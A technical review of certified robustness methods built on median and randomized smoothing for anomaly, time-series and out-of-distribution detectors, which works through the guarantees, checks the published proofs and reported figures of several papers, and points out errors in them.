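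Xiang and colleagues certify an object by checking that, for every permitted patch position, at least one of the blanked-out images still reveals the object. The check involves no random noise, so the certificate holds with certainty.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for median smoothing in one respect, because it requires a box with the right label to cover a certain share of the true box but doesn't limit how far the box extends beyond it. Even a box around the whole image would pass. This is reasonable for a defence against attacks that hide objects, since a car that brakes for an oversized pedestrian box is safer than one that fails to detect the pedestrian. However, the certified recall is not directly comparable with figures based on IoU.

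*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested the method of Xiang and colleagues against a specific patch attack, alongside defences without a proof. The certified method reached an AP of about 69% to 71%, while the best empirical defences stayed above 80% with one, two or three patches. Certified defences usually give up some performance in exchange for a proof, although a different attack might reverse the order. The certified method's computation also grows exponentially with the number of patches, because it has to consider combinations of positions.

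Certification is easier if the model only has to name the objects in an image, not locate them. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies such a model on MS-COCO and guarantees a precision of 56.0% at a recall of 50% against patch attacks. The smoothed YOLOv3 had a certified precision of about 30% at a recall of 11%, but against a different kind of attack, and it also had to put each box in the right place.

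## Alarms from a smoothed anomaly score

Median smoothing is simpler to apply to an anomaly detector than to an object detector, because the anomaly detector returns a single number for each input. This anomaly score measures how abnormal the input looks, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Factories use anomaly detectors to find damaged parts in photographs, and engineers use them to find faults in readings from servers and spacecraft.

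An attacker can lower the score of an abnormal input to prevent an alarm (an evasion attack) or raise the score of a normal input to cause a false one (an availability attack). Enough false alarms can make a detector useless. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) uses median smoothing to defend detectors of faulty sensor readings against both attacks.

Ordinary anomaly detectors are easy to fool with adversarial perturbations. In *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) attacked five detectors that look for defects in photographs of toothbrushes. They measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random abnormal input a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. Without an attack, the five AUROCs were between 85% and 100%. When the attack could change each value in a photograph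 by up to 2/255, all five fell to zero, meaning that every damaged toothbrush scored lower than every intact one.

### From a bounded score to a guaranteed alarm

A smoothed detector raises an alarm when the median of its noisy scores exceeds a threshold t. Let L and U be the lower and upper limits on the median for a perturbation budget ε. No perturbation within the budget can suppress the alarm if L is above t, or trigger a false one if U is at or below t. If t lies between the two limits, the certificate gives no guarantee.

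Suppose the noisy scores of an input follow a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. At ε/σ = 1.44, the median is guaranteed to stay between 5.56 and 8.44, so a detector with a threshold of 5 will raise the alarm under any perturbation of size up to ε. If the threshold is 6, the detector still raises the alarm on the unperturbed input, but the proof doesn't rule out a perturbation that prevents it.

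As with votes, the guarantee covers wrong decisions as well as right ones, including a missing alarm for a cracked bottle.

### A threshold on the median is a vote

Let s be the share of noisy scores above t. Comparing the median with t gives the same decision as a majority vote in which scores above t count as "alarm" and the rest as "no alarm", except possibly when s = 1/2.

For continuous scores, the radius of the guarantee is also the same.

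1. The lower limit L is the Φ(−ε/σ) percentile of the noisy scores.
2. L is above t when the share of scores at or below t, which is 1 − s, is smaller than Φ(−ε/σ).
3. Since Φ(−ε/σ) equals 1 − Φ(ε/σ), this condition is the same as s > Φ(ε/σ).
4. Solving for ε gives ε < σ · Φ⁻¹(s).

An alarm therefore has a certified radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(s), the same radius that Cohen and colleagues proved for a vote between two classes. If the detector raises no alarm, the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − s). In the example with a threshold of 5, 97.7% of the scores are above the threshold, so the radius is 2σ, or 0.5 when σ is 0.25. Nobody can prove a larger radius from s alone, because the flat worst-case classifier applies here too.

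The finite-sample certificates also agree. With 2,000 noisy copies and the settings that Chiang and colleagues used for object detectors, the lower limit on the median and the Clopper–Pearson bound on the vote share both require at least 1,899 scores above t.

A defender who worries more about missed defects than false alarms can replace the median with a higher percentile. Suppose 30% of an input's noisy scores are above t. The median raises no alarm, and that decision has a certified radius of 0.52σ. The 90th percentile raises an alarm whenever more than 10% of the scores are above t, so it raises one here, with a certified radius of (1.28 − 0.52)σ = 0.76σ. With the 90th percentile, a normal input gets a certificate against false alarms only if far fewer than 10% of its noisy scores are above t.

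A majority vote is enough when a detector only has to answer yes or no, and *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) uses one to certify a malware detector. It bounds the vote share with the Wilson score interval, whose stated confidence is only approximate, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound always reaches at least the stated confidence.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also uses a vote, to flag malicious network traffic. In every test, the share of correct decisions that survived an attack exceeded the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a conservative bound computed from only 200 noisy copies. But the attack was designed against a different model and transferred, so a direct attack might have narrowed the gap. The two percentages also have different denominators, as the paper notes,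 because the first excludes inputs the detector misjudged before the attack.

### One sample for every threshold

A vote records only whether each noisy score exceeded one threshold. Median smoothing keeps the scores, and its bounds L and U don't depend on the threshold t, so an operator who gets too many false alarms can raise t and get the new guarantees without running the model again. L and U also hold for all thresholds at once, at the stated confidence, as long as the defender chose the budget before looking at the scores.

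The certified limits on the anomaly score also give a worst-case AUROC, which covers every threshold. In the worst case, each abnormal input's score drops to its lower limit and each normal input's score rises to its upper limit. An abnormal input is certain to score higher than a normal one under attack if its lower limit is above the normal input's upper limit. The share of abnormal-normal pairs that meet this condition is a lower bound on the AUROC under attack.

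For example, suppose three abnormal inputs have median scores of 5, 8 and 9, and three normal inputs have 2, 4 and 6. The abnormal input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. If every median can move by up to 1.2 in either direction, the abnormal inputs could drop to 3.8, 6.8 and 7.8 and the normal ones could rise to 3.2, 5.2 and 7.2. Six pairs would still be in the right order, so the AUROC is guaranteed to be at least 67%. If the attacker can alter only the abnormal inputs, seven pairs are sure to stay in the right order and the guarantee is 78%.

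A guaranteed AUROC below 50% means that the bounds are too wide to rule out an attack that puts many pairs in the wrong order, not that the detector is worse than guessing.

### Certifying a detector of factory defects

Cao and colleagues published certified AUROCs in 2024 for their detector, AdvRAD, which uses a diffusion model trained only on photographs of intact products. AdvRAD adds noise to a photograph, removes the noise in a single step, and bases the anomaly score on the largest difference between the result and the original. The model reproduces an intact surface almost exactly but tends to replace a scratch with intact material, so a defect produces a large difference.

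The usual defence of putting a diffusion denoiser in front of an ordinary detector works poorly here, because the denoiser removes the defect along with the adversarial perturbation. On MVTec AD, a benchmark of 15 kinds of product and material, this defence averaged at most 53.2% AUROC under one attack, while AdvRAD averaged 81.1%. On a second benchmark, a stronger attack that averaged gradients over 20 random draws of noise lowered AdvRAD's average AUROC from 81.3% to 73.9%.

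For the certified figures, they smoothed AdvRAD's scores with Gaussian noise and tested four MVTec AD categories.

| Category | No attack, σ = 0.125 | Radius 0.1, σ = 0.125 | No attack, σ = 0.25 | Radius 0.1, σ = 0.25 | Radius 0.2, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Toothbrush | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 98.1% | 91.7% |
| Wood | 98.3% | 84.8% | 96% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
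| Bottle | 99.9% | 92.0% | 66.5% | 28.8% | 12.4% |

The 98.2% for grids is the best result at radius 0.2, but the method's performance depends heavily on the product. For bottles, the larger noise level hides so much of the defects that the AUROC drops to 66.5% before any attack. Noise also makes classifiers less accurate, but it hides a small defect more easily than a whole object.

At σ = 0.125, all four certified AUROCs are zero at radius 0.2, even the one for grids, which is 99.9% at radius 0.1. This is probably because, with only 100 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified at 99.9% confidence is 1.5σ, and 0.2 is 1.6σ.

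The certified radii are also much smaller than the attacks in the other tests. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 256 by 256 colour image by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 3.5, more than 17 times the largest certified radius.

### Why a majority doesn't bound the average

Cao and colleagues give no proof of the theorem behind these figures. They raise the alarm when the average of the noisy scores exceeds the threshold. According to the theorem, if a share s of the noisy scores, more than one half, is above the threshold, then the average stays above it for every perturbation smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(s).

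The average score can be below the threshold even when most of the scores are above it and there is no perturbation. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the detector scores 1.1 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0 on the other 40%. The average is 0.66, so the detector raises no alarm. The theorem also fails for normal inputs. If the threshold is 5 and the scores are 0 on 90% of the copies and 100 on the rest, the average is 10. The detector raises a false alarm, although the theorem guarantees no alarm up to a radius of 1.28σ.

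The second case is probably more realistic for AdvRAD. Its score is a maximum over the whole image and can't be negative, so a few very high values could easily pull the average above the median. Symmetric scores for the clean input would not be enough for the theorem to hold, because a perturbation can make them lopsided.

The theorem becomes correct if the median replaces the average, and it is then the equivalence between medians and votes. The published figures should still hold for a detector that uses the median, because a decision counted towards the certified AUROC only if enough of the noisy scores were on the right side of the threshold, which is the condition that certifies the median. The 98.2% figure is unproven for the detector that uses the average.

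### Time series and dynamic time warping

Liu and colleagues use the median from the start, so their alarms have valid l2 certificates. But they argue that the l2 norm is a poor measure of change for sensor readings, which often arrive slightly early or late. In the l2 norm, delaying the spike in the series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) by one step is a larger change (1.41) than removing it (1).

Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns two series before comparing them. It matches each reading in one series with one or more readings in the other, keeping them in order and pairing the two ends. The DTW distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between matched readings, for the matching that makes this sum smallest. For the shifted spike it is 0. A limit w sets how many steps apart two matched readings may be. (The definition in the paper allows only as many pairs as there are time steps, which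 would rule out any warping, so it must be a slip.)

The defence makes 1,000 noisy copies of a window of 50 time steps, partly denoises each one, and takes the median of their anomaly scores. The percentile lemma gives an l2 radius r within which the decision can't change. Liu and colleagues convert r into a dynamic time warping (DTW) radius e using the Keogh lower bound, which is quick to compute and never exceeds the DTW distance.

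The Keogh bound measures how far another series goes outside an envelope around the original series. At each time step, the envelope runs from the original's lowest to its highest reading within w steps. The bound is the square root of the sum of the squared excesses, so it is 0 for a series that stays inside the envelope.

Liu and colleagues define e as the smallest Keogh bound of any series outside the l2 ball of radius r, so every series outside the ball has a DTW distance of at least e. A series with a DTW distance below e must therefore be inside the ball, where the detector's decision can't change.

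This argument is correct, but it means that the DTW certificate covers only series that the l2 certificate already covers, and not all of them. An attack that shifts a large spike by one step is still not covered if the shifted series lies outside the l2 ball.

### An error in the warping radius

To calculate e, let the slack at each time step be the distance from the reading to the farther edge of the envelope. Let M be the largest slack and A the square root of the sum of the squared slacks. If r is no larger than A, the paper sets e to 0. Otherwise, its formula is

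e = √(M² + r² − A²) − M.

The proof in the appendix looks for a series that reaches the edge of the l2 ball while going outside the envelope as little as possible. It uses up the slack at every step and then puts all the remaining change on the single step with the largest slack. But spreading the remaining change over the steps, in proportion to their slack, requires less excess. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the original is at most A plus the excess, so a series at distance r must have an excess of at least r − A. Proportional spreading reaches this minimum exactly, and the correct formula is

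e = r − A.

If two time steps each have a slack of 1 and r = 2, the printed formula gives 0.73. Moving both readings by 1.414 in the direction of the slack also reaches the edge of the ball, and exceeds the slack by 0.414 at each step, which gives a Keogh bound of 0.59.

This alone doesn't disprove the theorem, because the true DTW distance could be larger than the Keogh bound. The five-step series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) does disprove it. With w = 1, the slacks are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so A is 1.73 and M is 1. For r = 2.82, the printed formula gives e = 1.44 and the correct one gives 1.09.

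The attacked series (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) is at l2 distance 2.83 from the original, just outside the ball. Matching the −1 with the second 0 and the 2 with the 1 gives a DTW distance of at most 1.41, which is inside the printed radius. A linear anomaly score that rises in the direction of this attack, with its threshold 2.82 from the original, would raise an alarm for the attacked series but not for the original, so the theorem is false as printed.

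An appendix gives another formula, for other norms, that overstates the radius even more. It subtracts only the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the envelope. In the five-step example that radius is 0, so the formula gives a DTW radius of 2.82. The NeurIPS page for the paper by Liu and colleagues shows no correction.

The correct radius is positive exactly when the printed one is, so the error doesn't affect the share of inputs that have some guarantee. But a small printed radius is about seven times too large when all 50 steps have the same slack, though the two formulas agree when only one step has any.

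### The reported radii

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets, with σ = 0.5 and w = 4. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The rows below show how much the results varied. The mean radii are upper estimates because they come from the printed formula.

| Data | Detector | F1 without smoothing | F1 with smoothing | Inputs with a positive radius | Mean radius |
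|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP | COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51% | 0.037 |
| MSL | COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 56% | 0.057 |
| UCR-1 | COUTA | 0.672 | 0.949 | 69% | 0.177 |
| NIPS-TS-SWAN | TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 11% | 0.013 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99% | 0.189 |
| NIPS-TS-CREDITCARD | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.232 |

Smoothing raised the F1 score in 13 of the 24 combinations and lowered it in the other 11. The share of decisions with a certificate is a poor measure of protection. For example, nearly all of the smoothed credit-card detector's decisions have a certificate, but its F1 score is almost zero and its AUROC is 30%.

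The certified F1 score is more informative because it counts an anomaly as found only if no attack within the budget can prevent the alarm. On SMAP, with σ = 1.0, the score was about 0.5 for evasion attacks with a DTW budget of 0.2. This figure relies on the printed radius, so the true guarantee may be lower.

Some of the largest reported radii are also impossible to certify with 1,000 noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence, that sample size limits the l2 radius to 2.46σ, or 1.23, and the DTW radius can't exceed the l2 radius. But the paper reports maximum DTW radii of 2.24, 2.32 and 2.35 for DeepSVDDTS on three datasets. Certifying the largest would take about five million noisy copies. The paper repeats the binomial formula printed by Chiang and colleagues, which wrongly allows the largest score in the sample to be used as an upper limit for any percentile. If the code uses the same formula,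 this could explain the excess.

On UCR-1, raising the noise level σ from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the share of inputs with a guarantee, meaning a positive radius, from 51% to 83%. The F1 score peaked at 0.949 with σ = 0.5 and fell to 0.821 with σ = 2.0. Longer windows gave fewer inputs a guarantee, because each additional time step can add slack. On server data from the SMD dataset, this share fell from 93% for windows of 10 steps to 41% for windows of 200.

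The conversion works especially badly for short anomalies. If the anomaly is a single spike in an otherwise flat series, the envelope near the spike reaches down to the flat level, so a flat series lies inside the envelope and has a Keogh bound of 0. A positive DTW radius is then possible only if the certified l2 ball contains the flat series, which would require the detector to raise an alarm for that series too. A detector that correctly treats the flat series as normal therefore can't get a positive DTW radius for its alarm on the spike, however tall the spike is, although its l2 radius can still be positive.

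### The gain under attack

In their main result, Liu and colleagues improved the F1 score by up to 18.7 points over a defence certified in the l2 norm. They attacked the COUTA detector with perturbations of up to 1.0 in DTW distance.

| Data | No defence, no attack | No defence, attacked | l2-certified defence, attacked | DTW-certified defence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
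| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

These results are empirical because the attack budget is more than five times the mean certified radius on UCR-1 and further above it on the other datasets. A stronger attack could lower the results.

The experiment can't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a guarantee in DTW distance is essential for an effective defence. The detector decides whether to raise an alarm by comparing the median with the threshold, and the DTW radius, which is calculated separately, doesn't affect that decision. A majority vote with the same noise and denoiser would raise the same alarms. The gain must come from another difference between the two defences, such as the denoiser, the noise level or the use of an average instead of a median.

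The F1 scores are also uncertain. The undefended COUTA detector scores 0.675 on the SMD data in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.575 in another, a difference larger than the 7-point gain on that dataset. All the scores use point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any moment in it. *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detector* criticises such adjustments as heuristic. With point adjustment, an evasion attack has to suppress every alarm in a stretch for it to count as missed, so a detector can lose most of its alarms and keep a high F1 score.

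## Recognising unfamiliar inputs under attack

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object gives one of those ten labels to any picture, even a handwritten digit or a brick wall. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to flag such inputs before anyone relies on the label. Like an anomaly detector, it compares a score with a threshold, but the score usually comes from the classifier itself. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method that applies median smoothing to such scores and also uses the spread of the noisy scores.

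### OOD scores and two ways to attack them

The simplest OOD score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the probability the classifier gives to its most likely class. It relies on classifiers being less confident about unfamiliar inputs. The energy score uses the raw class scores instead, GEN uses the entropy of all the class probabilities, and fDBD estimates how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes. Stoica and colleagues treat a high score on any of the four as a sign of a familiar input.

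Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, define two attacks. The first raises the score of an unfamiliar input so that the detector accepts it. In their example, an attacker makes an image of a fog-covered road pass as normal, when a self-driving car should slow down. The second lowers the score of a familiar input so that the detector rejects an image the classifier could have handled.

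Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, found that small perturbations to familiar or unfamiliar inputs easily fool common detectors. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested many more detectors, including some designed to resist attacks. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the best detector they tested had an AUROC of 99.5% without an attack. The AUROC fell to 13.6% when the attack changed each pixel value in the familiar images by up to 8/255, and to zero when it changed the unfamiliar images too.

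Azizmalayeri and colleagues also trained a detector on adversarial examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 94.3% without an attack and 69.3% when both kinds of image were attacked. Such training takes a lot of computation and needs examples of unfamiliar images. ROSS requires neither, because it uses an already trained classifier.

### The median and the spread of the noisy scores

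ROSS relies on the assumption that noise changes the scores of unfamiliar inputs more than those of familiar ones. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) had already introduced PRO, a detector based on a similar observation. PRO searches for the small perturbation that lowers an input's score the most and uses the lowered score, whereas ROSS adds random noise and measures how much the scores vary.

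1. Make 25 noisy copies of the input, with σ = 0.1, and compute the base score on each.
2. Take the median of the scores, S_med.
3. Calculate how far each score lies from S_med, and take the median of these distances. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
4. Combine the two numbers into the final score:

S_ROSS = min(S95, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S95) · (1 + λ/MAD).

Despite its name, S95 is the 5th percentile of the median scores on held-out familiar images, so about 95% of familiar inputs score above it. The weight λ is 0.05. If the median is below S95, the formula returns it unchanged. If the median is higher, the formula multiplies the excess over S95 by a factor that grows as the MAD shrinks. Stoica and colleagues restrict this bonus to medians above S95 because some very unfamiliar images get scores that are steady but low.

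Suppose S95 is 0.70 and there are only five noisy copies.

| Noisy scores | Median | MAD | ROSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.70 + 0.10 × 6 = 1.30 |
| 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 + 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.85 |
| 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The median can't separate the first two inputs, but ROSS ranks the steadier one as much more familiar.

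The formula never moves an input across S95, so a detector with its threshold at S95 or lower flags exactly the same inputs with ROSS as with the median alone. The bonus changes the results only at stricter thresholds, which reject more than 5% of familiar inputs.

### Results without an attack

Stoica and colleagues follow the test procedure in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which treats unfamiliar inputs as the positive cases. The false positive rate is then the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Some researchers count familiar inputs as positive instead. Under that convention, the threshold would lie near S95, where ROSS and the median make the same decisions, so ROSS could hardly have changed the false positive rate.

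With GEN as the base score and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the median alone had a false positive rate of 53.79% and an AUROC of 83.73%. ROSS reduced the false positive rate to 45.77% but raised the AUROC by only one percentage point. The gain depends on the base score and the dataset.

| Familiar data | Base score | Median: false positives | Median: AUROC | ROSS: false positives | ROSS: AUROC |
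|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GEN | 53.79% | 83.73% | 45.77% | 84.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 47.25% | 84.25% | 43.98% | 84.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 53.10% | 87.49% | 45.95% | 84.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | fDBD | 40.11% | 86.79% | 40.31% | 86.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | GEN | 69.45% | 69.85% | 69.48% | 69.83% |
| ImageNet | GEN | 48.99% | 84.18% | 48.62% | 84.21% |

With fDBD, the median alone did slightly better on both measures, and its false positive rate was the lowest in the table. With the energy score, ROSS reduced false positives but lowered AUROC by three points. On ImageNet, ROSS made almost no difference. The CIFAR-100 row matches the paper's results for λ = 0.01. With the usual λ of 0.05, ROSS did slightly worse than the median on CIFAR-100, at 70.67% and 69.19%.

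The assumption about stability seems to fail on the larger datasets. When Stoica and colleagues ranked inputs by MAD alone, treating steadier ones as more familiar, the AUROC was 70% on CIFAR-10 but 34% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet. Figures below 50% mean that the unfamiliar images usually had the steadier scores. They say that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can become indistinguishable in their instability for large models, but in these results the expected pattern is reversed. ROSS loses little from this because its formula gives the median most of the weight.

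### Results under attack

The main attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient while keeping the perturbation within the budget. One version lowers the scores of familiar images, and the other raises the scores of unfamiliar ones. The table gives pairs of AUROC values on CIFAR-10, with the result for the attack on familiar images first.

| Detector | Up to 2/255 per value | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
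|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 72.0% / 56.9% | 52.4% / 24.1% | 26.0% / 3.5% |
| ROSS with GEN | 78.8% / 78.8% | 72.0% / 71.6% | 56.9% / 54.3% |
| fDBD | 76.2% / 69.5% | 58.9% / 43.5% | 35.5% / 17.9% |
| PRO with fDBD | 82.7% / 74.9% | 72.4% / 47.6% | 54.1% / 19.6% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0% / 81.0% | 74.3% / 74.6% | 59.1% / 58.8% |

ROSS withstands both attacks about equally well. PRO does better than ROSS at the smallest budget when the attack lowers the scores of familiar inputs, but much worse at the larger budgets when the attack raises the scores of unfamiliar inputs. The largest gap, 39 points, is the basis for the paper's claim of an improvement of up to 40 points.

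At a perturbation budget of 8/255, however, ROSS is not a usable detector. Even with fDBD, it flags at least 82% of the familiar images when it detects 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-100, every version of ROSS has an AUROC below 45% at this budget, which is worse than guessing.

More noise makes the detector better against strong attacks but worse when there is no attack. With σ = 0.025, ROSS with GEN had an AUROC of 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% under an attack that raised the scores of unfamiliar inputs by changing their values by up to 8/255. With σ = 0.25, the AUROC was 58.8% without an attack and 50.5% under the same attack.

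The attack results don't include the median alone, so they can't show how much the MAD contributes. Most of the improvement probably comes from smoothing. On CIFAR-100, the stability bonus made no useful difference without an attack, yet ROSS with GEN had an AUROC more than 30 points above plain GEN's under attack at 4/255.

### Why avoiding gradients doesn't stop an attacker

An attacker who knows the network can calculate gradients of the median and the MAD, although Stoica and colleagues argue that both are "inherently resistant" to gradient-based attacks because ROSS computes them without gradients. The median of the noisy scores is the base score on one of the copies, so its gradient is the gradient on that copy. The MAD is a difference between two such scores, so it also has a gradient almost everywhere.

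Random noise doesn't prevent this either. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack called expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients over many random draws. It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The same approach can shift most of the noisy scores in one direction, which shifts the median too.

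The PGD attacks in the table used gradients of the base score alone, without the noisy copies, median or MAD used in the full ROSS score. The results therefore mostly show how well a perturbation designed for the undefended score works against the defended one. Attacking only part of a system can make it look more robust than it is. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that one defence had an AUROC of 81.3% when the attack targeted its classifier, but 54.4% when it targeted the detector. The mismatch between the attack's target and the full system is probably smaller for ROSS, because its median is closely related to the base score.

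In the supplement, Stoica and colleagues also report an EOT attack on the full ROSS score, on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. But the attack used only five noisy copies, which may have been too few, since Salman and colleagues' attack kept improving up to about 128 copies.

Stoica and colleagues justify the simpler attack by citing a 2022 paper, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, as showing that EOT has no advantage at low noise levels. The paper finds that most stochastic pre-processing defences have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD.

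They also tried attacks that only query the detector, and these couldn't reliably reduce its performance at budgets up to 8/255. This is weak evidence, since *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that two well-known attacks of this type do poorly against randomised defences in general. It recommends averaging over the defence's randomness.

An attack on the full score could also exploit the bonus, because λ/MAD has no upper limit. If an attacker raises an unfamiliar image's MSP to almost 1 on most of the noisy copies, those MSPs barely differ, so the MAD shrinks towards zero and the ROSS score becomes very large. A minimum value for the MAD would limit this effect.

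### What a certificate for ROSS would require

ROSS's robustness is purely empirical, with no certificate. But the argument behind the band on the output distribution can bound both of ROSS's statistics. The following derivation is not in the paper.

Let S be the base score on a random noisy copy of the original input, and let r = ε/σ. After any perturbation smaller than ε, the median score lies between L, the Φ(−r) percentile of S, and U, the Φ(r) percentile.

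The MAD is harder to bound because the perturbation can also move the median from which it measures distances.

1. Choose a fixed number c. The distance |S − c| is also a numerical output, so the percentile lemma applies to it.
2. After the perturbation, the median of |S − c| therefore lies between the Φ(−r) and Φ(r) percentiles of the original distances from c.
3. The new median score is some number between L and U. Calculate the two limits for every c in that range.
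4. The smallest of the lower limits and the largest of the upper limits bound the new MAD.

Above S95, the ROSS score rises with the median and falls as the MAD grows. Its lower limit therefore uses the lowest possible median and the largest possible MAD, and its upper limit uses the highest possible median and the smallest possible MAD.

Suppose the noisy scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.015. With S95 = 0.70, the ROSS score is 1.29. At r = 0.5, the median can move only between 0.793 and 0.808, but the MAD, which starts at 0.010, can move between 0.006 and 0.017. The ROSS score is certain to stay between 1.06 and 1.71, an interval that the stability bonus makes more than forty times as wide as the median's.

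These limits assume the probabilities are known exactly. With only 25 noisy copies, σ = 0.1 and 99.9% confidence, even the median cannot be certified beyond an l2 perturbation of 0.07. The smallest attack in the tests can reach an l2 size of 0.43, and certifying the median against an attack of that size would take about a million copies.

### DISTRO and the average confidence

In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) set out to prove a limit on how confident an attack can make a classifier. Their system, DISTRO, puts a diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier and adds a second network that estimates whether the input is familiar. The theorem for l2 perturbations uses mean smoothing and applies to any classifier.

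Let p be the highest class probability after averaging over the noisy copies, and suppose it is above one half. For every perturbation smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), the theorem states that the highest average probability is at most

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p).

At p = 0.6, this limit is 0.80. For the same perturbations, the range-based bound on an average, which Liu and colleagues also give in an appendix, is Φ(2Φ⁻¹(p)), or 0.69 at p = 0.6. Above about p = 0.66, the limit of Franco and colleagues exceeds 1, so it gives no information.

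Their bound is loose for the same two reasons as the formula Wu and colleagues used for game rewards. It relies on a single maximum slope, and that slope is twice as steep as necessary. Halving the slope lowers the bound to 0.70 at p = 0.6.

Even the tighter bound uses only the average, but *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) also derives a bound from the whole score distribution. For example, if the noisy confidences are normally distributed around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the median can't exceed 0.605 under the same perturbations.

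Franco and colleagues use their limit to calculate a "guaranteed" AUROC, which is 88.97% for DISTRO on CIFAR-10. This figure is not a worst case, because they apply the limit to familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. The limit increases with p, so it ranks the certified inputs in the same order as p does without an attack. For a real guarantee, they would need to raise only the scores of the unfamiliar inputs, or raise those and lower the scores of the familiar ones.

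The calculation also gives a score of 0 to every input with p at or below one half. This is the best possible score for an unfamiliar input, even though an attack may be able to raise its confidence. At p = 0.45, for example, the range-based bound allows a perturbation of a quarter of σ to raise the average to 0.55. The radius in the theorem also varies with p, so the calculation doesn't describe an attacker with a fixed budget.

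DISTRO's separate guarantee for changes to each pixel value does cover the worst case. It comes from the second network, whose output Franco and colleagues bound layer by layer. If q is the probability this network gives to the input being familiar, and there are K classes, the combined confidence is at most

q · (K − 1)/K + 1/K.

With ten classes, if no permitted perturbation can raise q above 0.2, the confidence can't exceed 0.28. This bound guarantees an AUROC of at least 59.5% on CIFAR-10 when each value in the unfamiliar images changes by up to 0.01. Under actual attacks of that size, DISTRO had an AUROC of 83.2%, compared with 64.2% for *ProoD*, the earlier system it builds on. The guarantee was almost the same for both systems because it depends on the second network, not the denoiser.

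## Telling a slightly altered input from a clean one

The alarms discussed so far respond to content, such as a crack in a bottle or an object the model has never seen. A defender might also want an alarm for the attack itself, one that goes off for a slightly altered copy of a photograph but not for the clean original. A smoothed score is badly suited to this because the guarantee that limits how much an attacker can change it also means it will be nearly the same for both images.

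### Why a stable score can't separate them

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the median of some score exceeds a threshold, and that for 90% of clean inputs the certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the budget will trigger the alarm. The detector can then catch attacks within that budget on at most the other 10%, and this limit falls as the certificate covers more clean inputs. This is true of any score, even one trained specifically to recognise adversarial perturbations.

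A similar limit applies to an alarm based on a single noisy copy. If the alarm goes off for 5% of the noisy copies of a clean image, the formula for worst-case shares implies that it goes off for at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) + ε/σ) of the noisy copies of an altered version. This upper bound is 42% at ε/σ = 1.44 and 11% at ε/σ = 0.4.

Cullen and colleagues call the problem "detection without distinction", because attacked inputs can have certificates just as clean ones can. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certified radius around an adversarial example to measure the attack's strength, since a larger radius means that the smoothed classifier keeps the wrong label under larger changes to that input.

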